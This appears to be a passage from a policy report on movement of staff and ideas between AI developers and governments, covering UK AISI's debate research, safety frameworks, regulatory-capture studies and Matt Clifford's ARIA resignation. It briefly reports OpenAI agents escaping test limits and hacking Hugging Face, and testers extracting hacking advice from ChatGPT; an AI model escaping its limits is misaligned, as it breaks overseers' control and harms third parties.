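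In July 2025 UK AISI launched the Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £15 million. In its call for proposals, the institute listed debate between strong models, decided by a judge, among the methods it wanted to improve, and said that a set of its problems drew on a 2019 paper by Irving and Amanda Askell. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, which UK AISI published in February 2026, reports that the fund had reached £27 million and that the institute had chosen 60 projects from over 800 applications.

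Debate was only a small part of what the fund supported. The institute showcased three projects: a LawZero system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, research on incentives by economists at Yale and MIT, and a Stanford study of training algorithms.

### What carried debate

People working with Irving wrote most of the British documents on debate, as they had at DeepMind, and the subject became prominent at the institute soon after he arrived. The 2018 paper had been public for years by then. It interested academics, some of whom ran debate experiments without having worked at OpenAI, but there is no sign that the paper alone would have led a government to build a research team around the idea. The Canadian and Australian institutes joined as funders of the Alignment Project, which the British had designed.

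Irving and Jacob Pfau, another author of the safety case, left for Resolution. In February the institute had said a second round would open in the summer. By August, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, applications were closed and a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to run other academic grants. Budgets or government reorganisation could have caused the change, but it is also what one would expect if the programme depended on a few people.

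OpenAI's interests are harder to see in this history. The company put £5.6 million into the fund, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic and Microsoft also contributed. OpenAI said that its money had no effect on which projects the institute chose. The developers do gain from public research on a problem they need to solve, and debate also suits them because it is designed for a world in which someone builds systems more capable than their judges. Irving and colleagues wanted a safe method that would be competitive with unsafe ones. A government that doubted whether anyone should build such systems would probably have spent the money differently. But Irving answered "Now" when 80,000 Hours asked him when it would be right to slow down, so he does not treat the companies' pace as fixed.

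It is still uncertain whether debate works. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), human and AI judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single AI that argued for a wrong answer half the time. The gains mostly appeared when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent but did not help AI judges. That matters because human time is expensive, and the 2018 plan was to train AI models to stand in for people in most debates. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tested whether rhetorical tricks could sway human judges and concluded that judges' biases undermine the method.

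### Safety frameworks: from an evaluation group to the companies

Barnes also connects debate to the safety framework. After leaving OpenAI, she set up ARC Evals, which tested models for dangerous abilities. It was part of the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit that Paul Christiano, another author of the debate paper, founded after he left OpenAI. In December 2023 ARC Evals became independent and took the name METR.

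ARC Evals called its idea a responsible scaling policy. A developer writes down the level of capability it can handle safely with its current safeguards, and tests its models for signs that they are passing that level. If they pass it before better safeguards are ready, the developer stops deploying them or stops building stronger ones. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) added that outsiders should be able to check whether the developer follows its policy, and that the developer should not rush changes to it.

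Anthropic published the first such policy, with four "AI Safety Levels", on 19 September 2023. It cannot have got the idea from ARC Evals' general explanation, which came out a week later, on 26 September. But ARC Evals said at the time that it had been consulting several parties about these policies, and Anthropic thanked the group for originating the approach. This is a very clear case of an outside group passing on an idea. Former OpenAI staff largely created both organizations, but nobody had to change jobs for the idea to pass between them.

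After Anthropic published its policy, OpenAI released a "Preparedness Framework" in December 2023 and Google DeepMind released a "Frontier Safety Framework" in May 2024. Both could copy Anthropic's policy and had reason to, because a company without one now looked careless by comparison.

### From the companies to governments

The British government took up the idea of responsible scaling before Anthropic's competitors did. Anthropic's policy was about five weeks old when the science department published *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* in October 2023, before the Bletchley summit. The document listed "responsible capability scaling" first among its recommended practices. The department also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies.

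ARC Evals had direct access to the officials involved. The Frontier AI Taskforce, the unit that became UK AISI, had named the group as a partner in its first progress report that September, and Christiano sat on the Taskforce's advisory board. The department did not name the people who wrote its document, so an official who used to work at a company may have contributed to it, but the route through ARC Evals is better documented.

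At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks that set out when a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. Irving, a former DeepMind researcher, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that within days of arriving at the institute he was asked to help get the technical details of the wording right. He influenced the commitments through his expertise, but the British government already had the idea for them. The signatories included Samsung, the South Korean internet company Naver and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, none of which had a known tie to METR. They signed because governments asked them to, and by that point governments were bringing the idea to companies.

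In the European Union, the framework became part of how companies comply with the law. The AI Act requires the makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. The code of practice published in July 2025 describes how they can show this, starting with a "Safety and Security Framework". Independent experts drafted the code after consulting companies and campaigners. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed while Meta refused. METR now offers an example "Safety and Security Framework" for companies to adapt, listed in its *Published company policies*, but warns that the example is only illustrative.

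California went further with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. Lobbying is easier to see here, since Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before the governor signed it and said that it would formalise what Anthropic and other developers already did. But an earlier bill, sponsored by AI safety campaigners and vetoed by the governor in 2024, would already have required developers to write safety protocols. Anthropic's support probably made SB 53 easier to pass, but the company did not introduce the idea to the legislature.

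A developer that already has a framework has little to change to comply with a law that requires one. Rivals without a framework have to do more, and legislators may feel less pressure to require anything stricter. The public still gains something, since SB 53 adds the risk of a fine to the embarrassment of breaking a voluntary promise. Which effect is larger depends on what the legislature would otherwise have passed. The 2024 veto suggests that the alternative was a weaker law or none.

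### The authors of "Frontier AI Regulation"

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues had already made many of these proposals in *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023). They argued that companies' self-regulation would not be enough, and that governments would need ways to set safety standards, see what developers were doing, and enforce the standards, possibly by licensing the most capable models. They proposed that, in the meantime, developers assess risks before release, let outside experts examine their models, match safeguards to the assessed risk, and keep watching for new dangers after release.

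Of the 24 authors, four listed OpenAI among their affiliations and two listed Google DeepMind. One of the OpenAI authors, Jade Leung, joined the British government later that year. The European Commission appointed Markus Anderljung, of the think tank Centre for the Governance of AI, as a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the EU code, though this was not a government job. Some authors had already worked in or advised government before the paper came out. Kevin Wolf, a lawyer, had been a US assistant secretary of commerce, and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz was on President Biden's council of science advisers.

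Governments have since adopted most of the paper's milder proposals. The Seoul commitments and the EU code cover risk assessments and safeguards matched to risk. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. SB 53 requires developers to report serious incidents and protects whistleblowers, both in line with the paper. UK AISI provides outside scrutiny, but only with the companies' consent.

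These matches do not show that the paper caused the policies. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) lists it alongside the British document, the EU's AI Act and Biden's order as places to find similar requirements, and most of them were being prepared at the same time. Anderljung's role in Europe is the best evidence that one of its authors brought the proposals into an official text, but he was one of several chairs and vice-chairs, and the AI Act already required much of what the code describes.

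Licensing is the most informative case because the proposal failed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, two months before the paper came out. The proposal therefore had a powerful company behind it, and Leung, who co-wrote the paper, went on to senior posts at UK AISI and in Downing Street. Britain, the EU and California have nevertheless all declined to license frontier models, which suggests that a post in government is not enough to get a former employer's proposals adopted.

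Critics had suspected that licensing would protect the companies that already had models. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) questions this, because technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep competitors out. A more common worry now is that companies want rules too weak to matter. Governments adopted the proposals that burdened developers least, which could support that worry.

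### Cultural capture

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, looked for these effects by asking people who work on AI policy. In early 2024 they held 17 interviews, one of them with a group, mostly with American congressional staff, academics and think-tank experts. They left out anyone then employed by a company developing general-purpose AI. They asked which channels of influence companies were using in American policy, with these results:

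| Channel | What companies do | Interviews that named it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, hold private meetings and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shape research through funding and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold facts or release flattering ones | 9 |
| Status (a form of cultural capture) | Benefit from officials' respect for technical or social standing | 7 |
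| Media capture | Influence what the press reports | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give money, or favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delay the work of standards bodies | 1 |
| Information overload | Send officials more than they can assess | 1 |

The revolving door came up in at most six interviews. The experts disagreed about how much it mattered at the time, and some expected it to grow once there were regulations to interpret. They were much more worried about who decides what gets discussed. One said that Anthropic's scaling policy and the voluntary commitments companies made at the White House "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. The Seoul commitments, the EU code of practice and California's SB 53 all came after that interview, and the prediction seems to have been right.

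The sample was small, and the numbers measure how many people thought a channel was important, not how much it changed policy. Agenda-setting is easy to notice because companies do it in public, but influence through a job offer or a friendship is easier to hide, so the interviews may have missed more of it.

Wei and colleagues divide cultural capture into three parts: group identity, where officials see people in the industry as their own kind; relationship networks, where officials know and trust them; and status, where officials defer to people they consider brilliant or successful. Two interviewees described elected officials who wanted to be close to a "cool tech CEO" or to a fashionable subject. Another said companies present their engineers as the only people who really understand AI, and opponents of regulation dismiss experts outside industry as out of date. None of the interviewees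 thought American regulators had come to identify with the AI industry the way some researchers believe financial regulators did with banks.

Cultural capture is hard to detect because the people affected sincerely hold their views. A useful sign is that nobody considers a particular option. Irving gave a frank example in his farewell essay. When he left DeepMind, he thought that most of the safety research he would want to do belonged inside an AI developer. He came to call this "a bad take", and partly blamed his "AI lab blinders". In his view, safety teams at the companies consider a narrow range of strategies, partly because of what they are best placed to do and partly because of shared preferences and "a dose of groupthink". Working in government changed his mind, which suggests that such assumptions can fade when a person moves. But he began a senior government job with a company's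 idea of where important research happens, and outsiders would not have known this without his essay.

Safety cases are another possible example. They come from older industries, and Buhl and colleagues take their definition from Britain's Ministry of Defence. But *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a critique that draws on established safety engineering, finds that the version used for frontier AI has drifted from the original. Engineers in safety-critical industries develop a safety case over a system's whole life, so that it affects the design. AI researchers have tended to write one after developing the model, to justify deploying it. Writing it afterward suits a company that has already decided to build. A simpler explanation for the change is that AI researchers, at the institute and elsewhere, mostly read each other's work. That would be a mild form of cultural capture, whether or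 not any company wanted it.

### Ideas adopted on their merits

AI companies can have good policy ideas, and it is no surprise that an early proposal for supervising very capable models came from OpenAI. Wei and colleagues agree in principle. They count influence as capture only if it leads to a policy that goes against the public interest, so persuading officials to do something beneficial is not capture. Most of their interviewees did not think that American AI policy was captured at the time.

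The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* uses the term "capture" more widely. It counts 249 instances of capture mechanisms, with influence over public debate and knowledge among the most frequent kinds, and calls on policymakers to treat the problem as an emergency. But a company can also shape a debate by being right, and the count does not distinguish those cases from ones where the company benefits at the public's expense.

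The reply is convincing in the case of debate. UK AISI published the gaps in its own argument, outsiders found an error in the mathematics, and the fund backed many competing approaches. UK AISI probably would not have spent most of its grant money on alternatives if it had simply absorbed the idea from OpenAI.

It works less well for safety frameworks. Governments adopted them before anyone could know whether a company would obey one when doing so was against its interests, and the companies still set most of their own thresholds. The people who judged the idea promising had often worked with the people who proposed it. These problems don't make frameworks a bad idea, and a government without its own expertise had few others to choose from. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how officials who know they lack expertise go to the people who have it, including dominant companies that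 have a stake in the outcome. ARC Evals, which advised British officials in 2023, did not sell AI models, though its founder had learned about them at OpenAI.

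## What studies of other sectors found about staff who move in and out of government

A handful of AI careers cannot show whether moving between companies and government generally changes how people behave. Researchers have better data in other sectors. American patent examiners make hundreds of thousands of recorded decisions, Washington lobbyists must report what their clients pay, and share prices react to a new appointment within a day. Most of these studies measure contacts or career incentives. Ideas are harder to measure, and only the work on central banks comes close.

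### What clients pay lobbyists for

Lobbyists who used to work for members of Congress bring in about $350,000 a year on average, compared with about $170,000 for those who never worked in government, according to Draca's *Slowing Down the Revolving Door*. The gap does not prove that contacts are valuable, since Congress may hire able people who would have done well anywhere.

*Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separates the effect of lobbyists' contacts from that of their ability by examining what happens when a senator leaves office. A lobbyist who used to work for that senator knows as much about tax law and Senate procedure as before, but no longer has that contact in office. In US lobbying records, these lobbyists' revenue fell immediately by 24 per cent on average and did not recover.

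*The Power of K Street*, by Blanes i Vidal and colleagues, explains that former staff's revenue dropped sharply when their senator left. If the cause had been that weaker staff worked for senators whose careers were already fading, revenue would have declined gradually. The drop also appeared among former staff of a small number of senators who left unexpectedly, according to an early draft excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010).

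The dollar figures make the size of the effect easier to judge. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues equated the 24 per cent fall with about $182,000 a year, based on median revenue, in a passage reproduced in Conversable Economist's *Why Lobbyists Get Paid* (2012). Since $182,000 is 24 per cent of about $758,000, a typical former Senate aide was bringing in roughly $758,000 a year before the senator left and $576,000 afterwards. The loss lasted at least three years, by which time it would add up to about $546,000. (Draca's $350,000 is a weighted average calculated on a different basis, so taking 24 per cent of it would give the wrong answer.)

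The 24 per cent is the value of one contact. The remaining 76 per cent is the most that expertise could account for, because it also includes the value of everyone else the lobbyist knows in Washington. Contacts were worth more when the politician had more power. Losing a senior senator cost a lobbyist more than losing a junior one, and Draca reported a fall of only 9 to 10 per cent after a member of the House of Representatives left.

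These figures measure what clients were willing to pay, not whether any law changed, and clients can misjudge what they are buying. The figures also cover only registered lobbyists. *Shadow Lobbyists* (d'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2020) found that a lobbying firm's revenue rose by 10 to 20 per cent when former congressional officials joined it in related jobs without registering, so the official records miss some of the former officials who bring in revenue. Draca wrote that nobody could repeat the research in Britain because it does not require anything like the same disclosure.

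Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, compared contacts with expertise, using records on about 37,000 lobbyists from 1999 to 2008. They treated a lobbyist's campaign donations to a politician as a sign that the two knew each other. They measured expertise by how concentrated each lobbyist's work was across 76 issues, squaring the share of work on each issue and adding the squares. A lobbyist who does half their work on health, a quarter on defence and a quarter on tax scores 0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.375. A lobbyist who works on a single issue scores 1, and the average score was 0.34.

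Lobbyists tended to follow the politicians they knew. When a legislator moved from a health committee to a defence committee, lobbyists with ties to that legislator became more likely to work on defence, which would be unexpected if they were mainly selling knowledge of health care. Expertise also mattered. Politicians mostly kept in touch with lobbyists from their own party, but the experts among their contacts were more likely than the others to come from the opposing party. Clients paid extra for both contacts and expertise, though more consistently for contacts. Lobbyists tied to a party earned more when it was in power, but specialists did not earn more when Congress became busy with their subject.

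Both measures are rough. Donations picked up only 40.5 per cent of the known ties between former aides and the politicians they had worked for. A lobbyist can also work on one issue for years without knowing much about it. Bertrand and colleagues observed that large lobbying firms employed few people with technical training, even for work on biotechnology or nuclear energy. Researchers who have trained a frontier model are much scarcer than lobbyists who mostly handle health bills, so expertise probably counts for more in AI than in lobbying.

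Contacts also lose value over time. Luechinger and Moser (2020), in *The European Commission and the revolving door*, studied companies that hired former European Commissioners over a 29-year period. Share prices rose on news of the hires, and rose more when the commissioner had left office less than two years earlier. Bils and Judd built a theoretical model of the same process, in which a star lobbyist loses influence as the people they know also leave government.

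The Senate result is the closest measured parallel to a company leaving the frontier. If OpenAI left the frontier, a former manager now in government would still have friends at the company, but those friends would control less that the government wanted. If the parallel holds, the contacts would quickly lose much of their value, while whatever the manager had learned about testing models would stay useful longer.

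### What a company gains when its staff join government

The best-known evidence on people going into government comes from the stock market. Luechinger and Moser (2014), in *The value of the revolving door*, collected the company ties of every Senate-confirmed appointee to the US Defense Department under six administrations. They then calculated the "abnormal return" on each company's shares when the appointment was announced, which is the part of the price change that general market movements do not explain.

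Luechinger and Moser reported in an article about the study that the abnormal return averaged 0.82 per cent over one day and 0.84 per cent over two. The one-day return is about $82 million for a company worth $10 billion. Close competitors' shares did not move, although an appointee who merely brought useful knowledge of the industry ought to help competitors as well. In an earlier version of the study, they found that the gains were larger for top posts and for appointments that investors had not expected. Shares also rose when a company hired someone from the department.

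So investors expected the particular company to benefit. They may have been wrong, and the study did not check whether the company later won more contracts. An appointment can also be a sign that an administration already favours a company, in which case investors were reacting to favour that the appointee did not cause.

The Defense Department buys weapons from the companies its appointees come from, while UK AISI is not a major customer of the developers it tests. The comparison with defense appointees therefore fits posts that influence government purchases of AI better than the testing bodies. It also suggests that any benefit would go to one company and depend on seniority.

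Central banks provide evidence on the ideas people bring from earlier jobs. Their boards set interest rates, and members come from private finance, the civil service and universities. In *Bankers, Bureaucrats, and Central Bank Politics*, Adolph (2013) compared the careers of central bankers from dozens of banks in rich and developing countries with the policies they chose. In a later summary, Adolph reported that central banks with many former financiers on their boards delivered lower inflation.

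Two explanations fit this. People may absorb the financial sector's dislike of inflation and keep it when they change jobs, which Adolph calls socialisation. Or they may want to go back to finance and avoid policies that their next employer would dislike. Adolph found that working in a sector before joining a central bank strongly predicts returning to that sector afterwards, which makes the two explanations hard to tell apart. A government that wanted low inflation could also have appointed financiers to the board for that reason.

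Low inflation does not favour any one bank, and many people who have never worked in finance want it. Adolph's finding therefore separates a sector's outlook from a company's interests, which the Defense Department study cannot do. If the same is true of AI bodies, changing who runs them will change their priorities even when no company gains. Irving and Leung have given up their full-time posts at UK AISI, which will allow a small test of this. If the institute's research topics stay much the same over the next two years, either the alumni's backgrounds mattered less than the critics suppose or their successors have learned to think like them.

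### Going easy on a future employer

Economists have two theories about how the hope of a later job affects officials. One is that officials go easy on the companies they want to work for. The other is that officials are stricter because they try to do their job well, knowing that companies want to hire people who are good at it.

The most detailed evidence of leniency comes from the US patent office. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked just over a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and identified which examiners later left to work for law firms that file patents. The office allocates applications within a technical unit roughly at random, so examiners can't pick easy cases from a firm they like. The law firm's name is printed prominently on the paperwork, and supervisors usually approve a junior examiner's decision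 with little scrutiny.

Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the decision with a short equation:

y = θx + η + ε

Here y is how much protection an examiner grants a firm, and x is how much the examiner wants to work there. The other two terms together are the protection the examiner honestly thinks the firm deserves, and η is the part of that opinion that may be correlated with wanting the job. Capture means that θ is greater than zero, so that wanting the job leads to better treatment, all else equal. But nobody can observe x, and an examiner might approve a firm's applications because they were good, then later join the firm because its work was good.

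Tabakovic and Wollmann found that patent examiners' grant rates were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher for firms that later hired them than for other firms. The average grant rate was 63 per cent. The difference barely changed when Tabakovic and Wollmann allowed for some firms submitting better applications, and fell only slightly when they allowed for some examiners granting more patents to all applicants.

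They then tried to rule out honest admiration in several ways:

- **Nearby firms.** People usually choose an area to work in as well as an employer. Examiners granted about 5 points more patents to other law firms in the same postal district as the one that eventually hired them.
- **Hiring booms.** Firms hired three times as many examiners in strong years such as 2005 as in weak ones such as 2009. The leniency was concentrated in the years when firms were hiring.
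- **Old universities.** Examiners often took jobs near where they had studied. Those who later left for law firms were more generous to firms near their old university, and those who stayed at the patent office were not.
- **Quality.** Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that weaker applications were getting through.

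Together, these findings are strong evidence that some examiners were trying to please potential employers. Tabakovic and Wollmann note that a tacit understanding, or ordinary politeness towards a possible future boss, would produce the same pattern in the data as an explicit deal. They also warn against concluding that the government should ban such moves, because a ban could deter good people from joining the patent office and the prospect of a better job may make examiners work harder.

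Credit rating agencies face a similar problem, though they are private companies. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, studied analysts who left an agency to work for a company they had rated. Before the analysts changed jobs, their ratings of their future employers became more favourable relative to other agencies' ratings of the same companies. They did not inflate their ratings of other companies. Tabakovic and Wollmann put the effect at a modest 10 per cent or so of a standard deviation in ratings.

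*The job rating game* (Kempf, 2020), a study of analysts at the rating agency Moody's, found signs that the prospect of an outside job can both encourage good work and bias it. Investment banks were more likely to hire the accurate analysts, and on average these analysts treated their future employers no differently from anybody else. But in their last year at Moody's, their ratings of the future employer's securities became less accurate, according to ProMarket's *Revolving Doors in the Private Sector*. An analyst may be accurate for years and become less reliable only when a particular job is in sight.

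Some officials also adjust their careers to protect a later job. A 2007 US law barred congressional staff who earned at least 75 per cent of a member of Congress's salary from lobbying their former colleagues for a year after leaving. Wirsching examined every full-time congressional staffer from 2001 to 2016 and found that some kept their pay just below that limit, giving up salary to stay attractive to lobbying firms.

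### When toughness gets people hired

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, loses many of its lawyers to the private firms that defend companies against it. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) followed the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. Overall, the evidence suggested that lawyers who went on to defence firms had enforced the rules aggressively to show off their skill, rather than seeking softer results to please future employers, although there was some evidence of leniency too.

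Law firms have reason to prefer lawyers who won fraud cases at the SEC over those who lost them, because clients accused of fraud want a lawyer who knows how to win such cases.

The study covers only cases that reached litigation, a significant limitation that watchdog investigator Michael Smallberg raised in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*. His group had found former SEC employees in touch with current ones long before that stage, when the agency could still drop an investigation quietly. An SEC lawyer who is tough in court, where everybody is watching, could still be lenient about which cases get there.

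Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) found a similar result in bank supervision by a different method. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, they used online CVs to trace the careers of more than 35,000 current and former American bank regulators. More people both joined and left regulatory agencies in states and periods with intense enforcement. If banks were rewarding leniency with jobs, regulators should have left for industry most often when enforcement was weak. Lucca and colleagues think time at a regulator serves as training, which banks value more when rules are strictly enforced.

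Schooling also has a risk, since an official who expects to sell their knowledge of complicated rules has little reason to want simple ones. The data cover jobs but not individual decisions, so they could miss a few lenient regulators among thousands of strict ones. The data also include only people who posted their CVs.

Regulators also struggle to keep staff. According to Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight*, 88 per cent of the people who started in bank regulation in 1988 were still there three years later, compared with 64 per cent of those who started in 2008. The most educated left soonest. Lucca and colleagues warned that restricting moves could make it harder to attract good people, and Tabakovic and Wollmann had the same worry about patent examiners.

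The patent and SEC results conflict less than they appear to, partly because the studies made different comparisons. deHaan and colleagues compared lawyers with other lawyers, while Tabakovic and Wollmann compared how the same examiner treated different firms. A lawyer can be tougher than their colleagues and still go easier on one favoured defendant. The jobs also differ, since SEC lawyers win or lose in public and gain a reputation either way, whereas few people notice a patent grant besides the firm that receives it. More recent work leans towards explanations of this kind. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025), a literature review on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, argues that whether the revolving door is desirable can vary by agency.

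### How far this applies to AI testing bodies

UK AISI and the US institute do not license models, fine companies or grade them, so their work does not closely resemble granting patents or rating credit. For the staff who attack models' safeguards, the SEC lawyers are probably a better comparison. Breaking into a model is difficult, the developer sees exactly how the testers did it, and the same skill is useful to the developer. A tester who wanted a job at OpenAI would have a better chance after finding a serious flaw in ChatGPT than after overlooking one. Davies and his team got hacking advice out of ChatGPT, which probably did not hurt their job prospects.

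People who decide what happens to a finding have different incentives from testers. Softening a public summary or advising a minister that a new law can wait demonstrates no technical skill, and people at the company may be the only outsiders who know about it. If staff at these bodies are lenient, they are more likely to be managers and policy staff than testers. In the best-known cases, the officials who left for AI companies also came mostly from policy jobs.

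The comparison with patents is more worrying in one respect, because frontier AI has so few employers. A patent examiner who wants to work in Chicago can please a few local law firms and be strict with the rest of the country. Someone who wants to work on frontier models has only a few possible employers, and those are the companies whose models they test. Based on the patent study, we would then expect mild leniency towards the whole industry, which outsiders would not see by comparing the institute's treatment of different companies.

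The pay gap between UK AISI and a frontier developer is also much larger than the one patent examiners face. At the patent office, an examiner with two years' experience earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a newly qualified patent attorney can start at up to $160,000. But researchers who accepted UK AISI's pay anyway are probably harder to tempt away than the average examiner.

Testers also have less scope to act alone than patent examiners, who decide most applications individually. Several people at UK AISI usually work on the same model, so colleagues might notice if a tester did poor work to help a company.

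Statistics are unlikely to settle whether AI testing bodies favour their staff's future employers. If a body made simple yes-or-no decisions with a bias of ten percentage points, about the size of the patent effect, a researcher would need roughly 340 decisions about future employers and as many about other companies to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual standard of significance. No AI institute has published results on anything like that number of models. The lack of measured favouritism is therefore only weak evidence that there is none, and critics will have to rely on documents and on people willing to talk.

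The US institute may already be becoming more like the sectors that researchers have studied. Its tests are still voluntary, but the White House has made British access to new models wait for American reviews. A review matters more to a company if it can cause delays, even when no law requires it. If American testing starts to delay releases, the patent study will become a better guide to how the institute's staff might behave.

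The lobbying studies apply most directly to people who move from government to the companies. Based on their findings, such a person's contacts should be worth most soon after they leave, and while the politicians they worked for are still in office. By the time Clifford joined Anthropic, both prime ministers he had advised, Sunak and Starmer, were out of power. He had probably kept plenty of contacts among officials, but the evidence from the Senate suggests that he had already lost much of what a lobbying client would have paid for.

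## Officials and advisers who go to work for AI companies

With Sunak and Starmer gone, Anthropic presumably wanted more from Matt Clifford than a direct line to Downing Street, including his knowledge of how a government makes decisions. Whoever drafts a national AI plan learns which proposals ministers rejected, which department can block a decision, and how far officials will go in a negotiation before they give way. Little of this is secret, but an outsider could take years to learn it. Tom Brake, who runs the campaign group Unlock Democracy, argued that taking such knowledge to a company soon after leaving government can weaken the state later, when it wants to argue for caution, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*.

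Clifford's contacts may also have kept more of their value than the American lobbying studies would predict. When a US senator leaves office, the senator's staff lose their jobs too, but British civil servants mostly stay when the government changes. The campaigner Tom Darling, probably exaggerating but not wildly, complained in openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI* that Anthropic now had a lobbyist with the phone number of every senior politician and official who matters.

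A company also gains credibility, because people assume that a respected official would not join a business they thought reckless. But an official hired partly for their independence looks less independent from the first day, which reduces this gain. Dean Ball helped to draft President Trump's AI Action Plan as a White House adviser in 2025 and joined OpenAI in July 2026, according to Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026). Darling described Ball's shock when people began attributing his online opinions to his employer.

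### Matt Clifford and ARIA

Clifford was running Entrepreneur First, a firm that backs people who want to start technology companies, when the government made him the first chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) in July 2022. ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2023) lists him as also being vice-chair, by September 2023, of the expert advisory board of the Frontier AI Taskforce, UK AISI's forerunner. Sunak chose him as one of two representatives for the Bletchley summit, and a week after it ended he answered questions about it from MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee.

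Under Keir Starmer, Clifford wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the government published in January 2025. The plan led to a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, according to Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns*. He stopped advising the prime minister later that year but stayed at ARIA.

On 31 July 2026 officials learned that Clifford intended to join Anthropic. McDonald, the science minister, later told MPs that they then assessed whether he could remain chair of ARIA, using the code of conduct for board members of public bodies. In August the business department's interim permanent secretary, its most senior civil servant, agreed to conditions under which Clifford would take no part in decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and there would be safeguards against the company gaining from information he saw at ARIA.

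Anthropic announced on Wednesday 2 September that it had appointed Clifford managing director of international affairs, in charge of its work with governments outside North America. He would join a 70-person policy and global affairs team, which Anthropic told The Stack was there to maintain "productive relationships with governments in every region". The company also said that he would recuse himself from matters involving Anthropic, and that ARIA's executives decide on purchases and on spending within research programmes (Figueiredo, 2026, *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*).

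On 4 September Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. In the committee's letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she first asked, on a separate matter, whether voluntary commitments from developers were still enough. In July several OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data.

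She then called Clifford's plan to keep both jobs a "clear conflict of interest", because ARIA invests public money in research, much of it involving AI. She asked what safeguards there were for ARIA's independence, what assessment had come before the decision, and what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. Finally, she asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious for recusal to solve.

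Clifford decided on Sunday 6 September to step down and announced it the next day, saying that he did not want his new role to distract from ARIA's work. The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out, while Clifford told Darling that nobody had asked him to resign. Both accounts may be true, since the department had approved the arrangement and had shown no sign of withdrawing its approval, but he would have had to keep defending it in public. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, asked him to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor, according to *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (Jones, 2026).

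The resignation did not satisfy MPs, and on the same day Liam Byrne sent Reynolds six questions in the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026). He wanted the government to publish its assessment, and asked whether anyone had considered how the arrangement would look to the public and whether ministers would review the rules on moves between senior policy posts and technology companies.

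McDonald replied to Onwurah on 18 September, the deadline she had set. He gave the dates and the conditions but did not include the assessment itself, and he did not answer her last question. He also set out new conditions for the two months that Clifford had left:

- Clifford had to stand aside from decisions affecting the wider AI sector if they might give Anthropic a disproportionate benefit.
- ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic.
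- Clifford could not use the chair to help Anthropic's fundraising or public profile.
- ARIA had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the conditions.

McDonald described the August conditions only in outline, so they may have included some of this. But the department seems to have wanted tighter controls for a two-month handover than it had thought adequate for an open-ended appointment. McDonald also asked officials to look at how the department could better manage conflicts of interest.

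ARIA's chair had a modest conflict of interest because he was going to work for one of its suppliers. ARIA holds a commercial licence with Anthropic, as it does with other AI providers. Anthropic said he had never been involved in the commercial discussions or been able to see them, because ARIA's executives handled them separately with outside lawyers.

Recusal works fairly well for a purchase like this, since somebody else can sign the contract, but it does little to stop people from using confidential information they already have. Darling argued that ARIA's chair has access to such information about British companies, and that Anthropic, which had bought at least four start-ups in 2026, might want to buy some of them. Clifford would still know what he had read in board papers, and no outsider could tell whether it affected his advice to his new employer.

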